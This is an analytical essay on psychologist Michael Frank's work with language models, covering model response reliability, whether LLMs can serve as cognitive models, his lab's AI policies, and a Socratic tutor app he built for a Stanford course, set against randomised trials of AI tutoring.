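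Frank's premise that models are very sensitive to wording needs some revision. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered paraphrased questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. But reversing the order of the options on a question about interest in politics moved people's answers by about 4.4 points, an OpenAI model's by 0.3 and a Mistral model's by 10.6, so researchers still have to check each model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this for current frontier models by repeating the same prompts and then changing details that shouldn't matter. These checks, long known as test-retest and parallel-forms reliability, are essentially Frank's first two rules.

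The best evidence that they still matter comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very easy prompts. One example is a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four, with an original question and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reached 92.4%.

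All five models solved at least one question in every group at least once, so one wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, just as one right answer is equally poor evidence that it will succeed next time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

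### Language models as cognitive models

Frank also argues, in *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023), that scientists can treat LLMs as cognitive models, artefacts that help them understand the human mind. He suggests that LLMs could serve as a model system for studying how language and reasoning emerge, as fruit flies do for geneticists.

Frank's main condition is open access. If a company keeps its training data secret, nobody outside can tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before. With an open model, researchers can look inside the network. They can also examine the training data, change it, retrain the model and see which abilities are lost. Hu, citing Frank, also argues that only open models allow researchers to work out how training data or design supports an ability. In their joint experiment, Hu and Frank had to leave out closed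 models because they needed the probability of every token, and they could follow OLMo through its training only because its developers had released the earlier versions.

Frank and Goodman's *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (2025) adds an argument based on what they call stimulus computability. A stimulus-computable model can take much the same input as a person in an experiment, such as the actual sentences or pictures, which many older cognitive models could not do. For their 2014 "dax" model, for example, Frank and Goodman had to specify the word's possible meanings and how many objects each one fitted. The model explained how a child might choose between the meanings, but not how the child sees a scarf or recognises the word. A model that starts from the picture and the sentence also has to recognise the objects and words, and researchers can test it on scenes they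 had not planned for.

Frank and Goodman also want cognitive models to learn from a human amount of data and be tested in careful experiments. These conditions exclude ChatGPT. An LLM that learns grammar from text shows that a learner can do so without having grammar built in. The amount of data matters because a model that needed trillions of words shows little about whether a child could learn grammar from a few million. In March 2026 Frank discussed the limits of such demonstrations with Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, on the podcast Many Minds.

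### Whether they are models or tools

In *Are language models models?* (2026), the computational linguist Philip Resnik rejects the claim by the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald that language models "serve as model systems". Frank had made much the same claim, though Resnik was not replying to him.

Resnik assesses the claim that language models are cognitive models using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a mind. He finds the claim problematic at the computational level, which concerns what problem the mind solves and why; poorly motivated at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps and representations the mind uses; and plainly false at the implementation level, which concerns the physical machinery. He considers language models good candidates for tools, but thinks that calling them cognitive models feeds the hype around them.

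Frank loses little by giving up the level of implementation, because philosophers have long argued that different physical systems could carry out the same mental process, and few cognitive models have ever resembled neurons. The computational level is a bigger problem for him, because an LLM's initial training rewards only the prediction of text, whereas people speak to tell, ask or persuade. On Frank's own account, children rely on those purposes to learn words.

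Frank and Resnik disagree about whether a language model has to work as a mind does to count as a model of one. Frank's 2023 definition, that the artefact should help scientists understand the mind, is too loose to settle this, since a microscope helps biologists understand cells but isn't a model of a cell. Resnik looks for a correspondence with the mind itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a system can imitate a human ability without using the same principles. The dispute is partly about the word "model", but at the algorithmic level it is also about whether language models and people do in fact share some of their representations and steps.

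Accurate prediction of human behaviour isn't enough to show that a model explains the mind. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, generally predicts such choices better than specialised cognitive models do. It still generally outperformed them when other researchers removed crucial information about the task from its prompts. Without that information, it can hardly have been reasoning about the task as the participants had. *The potential – and the pitfalls* (Shah and Varma, 2025) examines an assumption behind many of these comparisons, that a measure taken from a model corresponds to a particular measure taken from people. Researchers have to justify that link before a good match can support a theory.

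A more decisive test would start with an open model trained on about as much language as a child receives. Researchers would form a theory of which internal representation produces some behaviour, alter that representation, and check whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts. They would then use the theory to predict something new about children, such as which unfamiliar sentences they will misunderstand, and test those predictions experimentally. If the predictions held where simpler explanations failed, it would be hard to keep calling the model just a tool. Resnik would be right if researchers had to adjust the model after every experiment.

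The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Hu and Frank found that producing language is harder for both children and models, which is the kind of parallel Frank needs, but psychologists already knew this about children. The models trained on family recordings did not help predict when children learn particular words.

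## Language models as tools for research and teaching

At its hackathon in March 2023, Frank's laboratory looked for ways to use LLMs to do its existing research better and faster. Frank reported seven findings in *AI for psychology workflows hackathon*, most of them discouraging. Three years later, laboratory members use AI a great deal, and Frank has built a teaching tool with it.

### The hackathon's findings

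ChatGPT was bad at recalling facts. When asked for a scientist's biography, it produced something close to the truth, but with institutions and dates swapped at random. Frank attributed this to chatbots predicting what such a text generally looks like instead of looking up a particular person. He expected later systems to retrieve individual articles and facts, but thought that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard could not yet do so.

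The models did much better with text that the researchers supplied. They could pull details of a study's design from a paper or reformat the numbers in a table. But the laboratory could not get GPT-4 to consistently handle more than about 1,500 tokens (some 1,100 words). Most journal articles are several times longer, so someone had to prepare each one by hand, which took too much work for the method to be useful.

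Partly for this reason, the group easily thought of one-off uses, such as debugging a function or drafting a letter, but struggled to find workflows worth automating. To annotate papers automatically, a researcher has to write and test a prompt and reformat the papers. For 50 papers, this can take longer than annotating them by hand, but for 5,000, automation saves time.

Automation also works better if the researcher knows which answers to check. Suppose a model extracts the sample size from 1,000 papers, gets 50 wrong, and marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 45 of the wrong ones. A researcher could then correct those 45 by checking only 100 papers. The laboratory could not get reliable confidence ratings, so it would have had to check all 1,000 papers or accept the errors.

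Frank concluded that chatbots mainly sped up work that people already knew how to do. Someone who can't solve a problem can't tell whether the AI has solved it, or is even going in the right direction.

Frank called the lack of reproducibility a "massive weakness" for scientific use. Nobody can reliably repeat an analysis that consists of pasting text into a chat window. A program can send the text to the model instead, but the answers may still change without a fixed random seed. The company can also withdraw the model. OpenAI's plan to retire Codex would make studies that relied on it impossible to rerun, even if researchers had carefully saved their prompts. The laboratory could have run an open model such as Alpaca on its own computers, but Frank did not think cognitive scientists should have to become LLM engineers to make routine data handling slightly easier.

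### Which limits remain

The limit on input length no longer applies, and Frank's 2026 teaching tool takes in a whole encyclopedia article along with its instructions. Models can now also extract information from papers on a large scale. For *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), a model turned studies into table entries listing their participants, measures and findings.

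Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have made automation much easier. The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* describes simulations that an agent coded in minutes but would otherwise have taken days. Frank returned to the subject on 29 October 2026 in a fourth post on AI, *My lab's AI policies and norms*. He was enjoying using agents in his own research, while his students were amazed but also disoriented and sceptical.

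Agents also avoid part of the reproducibility problem. If an agent writes an ordinary program to analyse the data, other scientists can rerun the program after the company has retired the agent. But when the model itself has to read and judge each text, the result still depends on a particular version of the model, which the company can withdraw. Frank's teaching tool runs on a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so he could face this problem if he tries to repeat his pilot.

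Factual recall remains a concern. Frank wrote in February 2026 that he would not use a current commercial model as a tutor without giving it an article to work from. Todd Gureckis, another cognitive scientist, warns in *Lab AI Policy* (2026) that careless use can introduce subtle bugs and fabricated evidence.

Frank's own policy has three main rules. Members of the laboratory write every word of their papers themselves, so that people still understand and direct the research. Every paper states what AI was used for, ideally with the models and versions. Nobody submits a paper before an AI has reviewed it. Frank reads each paper first, often several times, and is embarrassed by how much the AI finds that he missed. He compares this to a program he wrote as a student, which played the word-search game Boggle and always found words he had overlooked.

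The Boggle comparison also shows how far his 2023 conclusion still holds. Frank could not find every word, but he could easily check that a word the program found was real. Similarly, an author who missed an error can usually confirm it once an agent points it out. AI can therefore help people with things they can't do alone, as long as the answer is easy to check. A review that finds no errors is much harder to check, so a reliable confidence rating would still be valuable there.

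Disclosure may also need to go further than Frank's rule requires. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it influenced. An agent that decides which participants to exclude can change a study's conclusion, while one that draws the graphs probably can't. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of such choices as they work.

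### The Socratic tutor

Frank's teaching tool replaces the reading response, a short text in which students react to an assigned reading. Frank considers reading responses mostly a terrible assignment. In a small seminar, the teacher can build the discussion on them, but in a large course they are tedious to write and read. Students could always write a response without doing the reading, and now they can have an AI write it.

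In early 2026, Frank and Goodman were teaching "Minds and Machines", Stanford's introduction to Symbolic Systems, which has up to 250 students. They wanted to use Socratic questioning, in which a teacher asks open questions that make students explain their reasoning and discover what they don't know. Doing this one-on-one would take too long, because 250 ten-minute conversations add up to almost 42 hours.

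They built an app to hold the conversations by describing what they wanted to Google AI Studio, which wrote the code. As Frank explains in *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses*, it works as follows:

1. The student chooses a reading, and the app puts the full text into the model's prompt. The readings come from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which Frank co-edits and whose licence allows this use.
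2. The model asks open-ended questions about the reading, over three to five exchanges.
3. If the model judges that the student understands the reading, it tells the student to download a transcript, which begins with a short assessment. If not, the student has to start again.
4. The student hands the transcript to a teaching assistant.

The app blocks copying and pasting so students can't paste in another chatbot's answers. It doesn't store conversations or check who is using it.

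Each section of the class alternated weekly between the tutor and an ordinary reading response, so an unusually interesting or dull reading would not bias the comparison. In a midterm survey, students rated the two on a scale from 1 (definitely the tutor) to 5 (definitely the reading response). The average was 2.2, with 61% preferring the tutor, 12% finding the two equivalent, and 17% finding the tutor worse. These figures leave 10% unaccounted for, and Frank doesn't say how many students answered.

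One student wrote that the tutor would pass anyone who was detailed enough in "spitting back the article". This complaint is more serious than a low rating because the tutor is supposed to check whether students understand the reading. Frank and Goodman could test the complaint by asking people to try to pass using only phrases repeated from an article. If most succeeded, the tutor would be checking little more than whether students had access to the text.

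The survey measured students' preferences, not their learning. Frank also suspects that the tutor is useful partly because it is new, and he opposes using such tools for all reading responses or assessments. He expects that students would get bored and find ways round them if they were everywhere. He planned a randomised experiment in a later term to measure both knowledge and attitudes, but appears not to have published results by early December 2026.

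Frank also answered the charge that he was handing an instructor's duty to a machine. In the original course, students wrote responses and teaching assistants read them. Now the students talk to the tutor and the assistants read the transcripts, which are more focused and slightly harder to fake. His answer is fair as long as the assistants do read the transcripts. But the model has also taken over the follow-up questions and the first decision on whether a student passes, and the student's complaint suggests that someone needs to check those decisions.

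### What trials of AI tutors have found

Randomised trials of other AI tutors show that they can help students learn, but much depends on how the tutor works and how students use it. One of the most favourable results comes from Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Their experiment took place in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023, with 194 students in the preliminary analysis. In the first week, one group worked on problems together in class with an instructor's help, while the other covered the same material at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week. Average scores on a test after the lesson were 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), and students gained about twice as much with the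 tutor.

Kestin had given the tutor the correct solutions and told it to encourage students to try for themselves before revealing one step at a time. Students at home also worked alone and at their own pace, so the tutor was not the only difference between the lessons. They took the test straight afterwards, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later. They also worked under supervision over Zoom, and as The Hechinger Report pointed out, it isn't clear that they would use the tutor regularly by choice.

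In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a much less favourable result among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. They then took a test without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later test score, compared with no AI |
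|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the plain chatbot used it as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* notes that students who received them did no better on the test than those who had practised alone. A high score with a tutor's help is therefore poor evidence of learning, so Frank's planned knowledge test needs to take place without the tutor.

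But a plain chatbot doesn't always do harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, a task much closer to Frank's reading response than mathematics practice is. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. Frank's tutor, which asks questions and doesn't write anything for the student to hand in, should encourage students to use AI to understand the material rather than to do the work for them.

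The best evidence from whole university courses comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, as Frank and Goodman had done, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce them first. The study covered 7,200 students, and exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in comparisons between classes and by 0.32 in comparisons between students. In 19 classes the tools included coaches that used Socratic questioning. But most instructors combined several kinds of tool, and the trial was too small to show which ones worked.

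Learning improved in that trial, but student satisfaction did not change. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI overestimated what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Contractor and Reyes found that AI users estimated their gains fairly accurately, but the three results together suggest that Frank's survey is an unreliable guide to whether his students learned more.

Frank's tutor does avoid the common problem of students ignoring it, because the conversation is the assignment. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who had access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach them in mathematics without giving answers. The students' scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other students gain from the same practice website without AI. The typical student sent Khanmigo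 a message in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Frank's experiment will need enough students to detect a realistic effect. Each of two groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² students for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. If *d* is 0.26, that is about 230 per group, or 460 in all, nearly twice the size of the course. He could run the experiment over several terms, or keep the alternating design, test students on every reading, and compare each student's results under both methods.

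Frank would also need to record how long students spend on each assignment. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners spent an average of 13.3 minutes with a Socratic tutor, compared with about 7 minutes when an AI gave them the answer or an explanation, yet they found the tutor less demanding. If Frank's students learn more with the tutor, this may be because they spend longer on the reading. That would still be useful to know, but it would not show that Socratic questions are better than other ways of spending that time.

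### Frank's view of AI in education

The pilot did not make Frank optimistic about AI in education generally. He wrote that LLMs "cause way more problems than they solve, at the moment", mainly because they can now produce decent answers to many college assignments. He thinks universities may have to return to handwritten and oral exams, although LLMs could still help in a few places, such as giving students individual questions and feedback on a reading.

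Some evidence supports his concern about students. FutureEd cites *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort needed for learning. The favourable trials don't refute Frank's view, because they measured learning with supervised tests, while much of his concern is that teachers can no longer trust unsupervised work. Students might learn more with AI and still hand in essays that don't show a teacher what they know.

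Frank doesn't think his own tutor is safe from this either. If such tools become common, he expects someone to write a browser extension that connects the chat window to another model. The assignment would then consist of one copy of Gemini, with access to the reading, questioning another copy without it.
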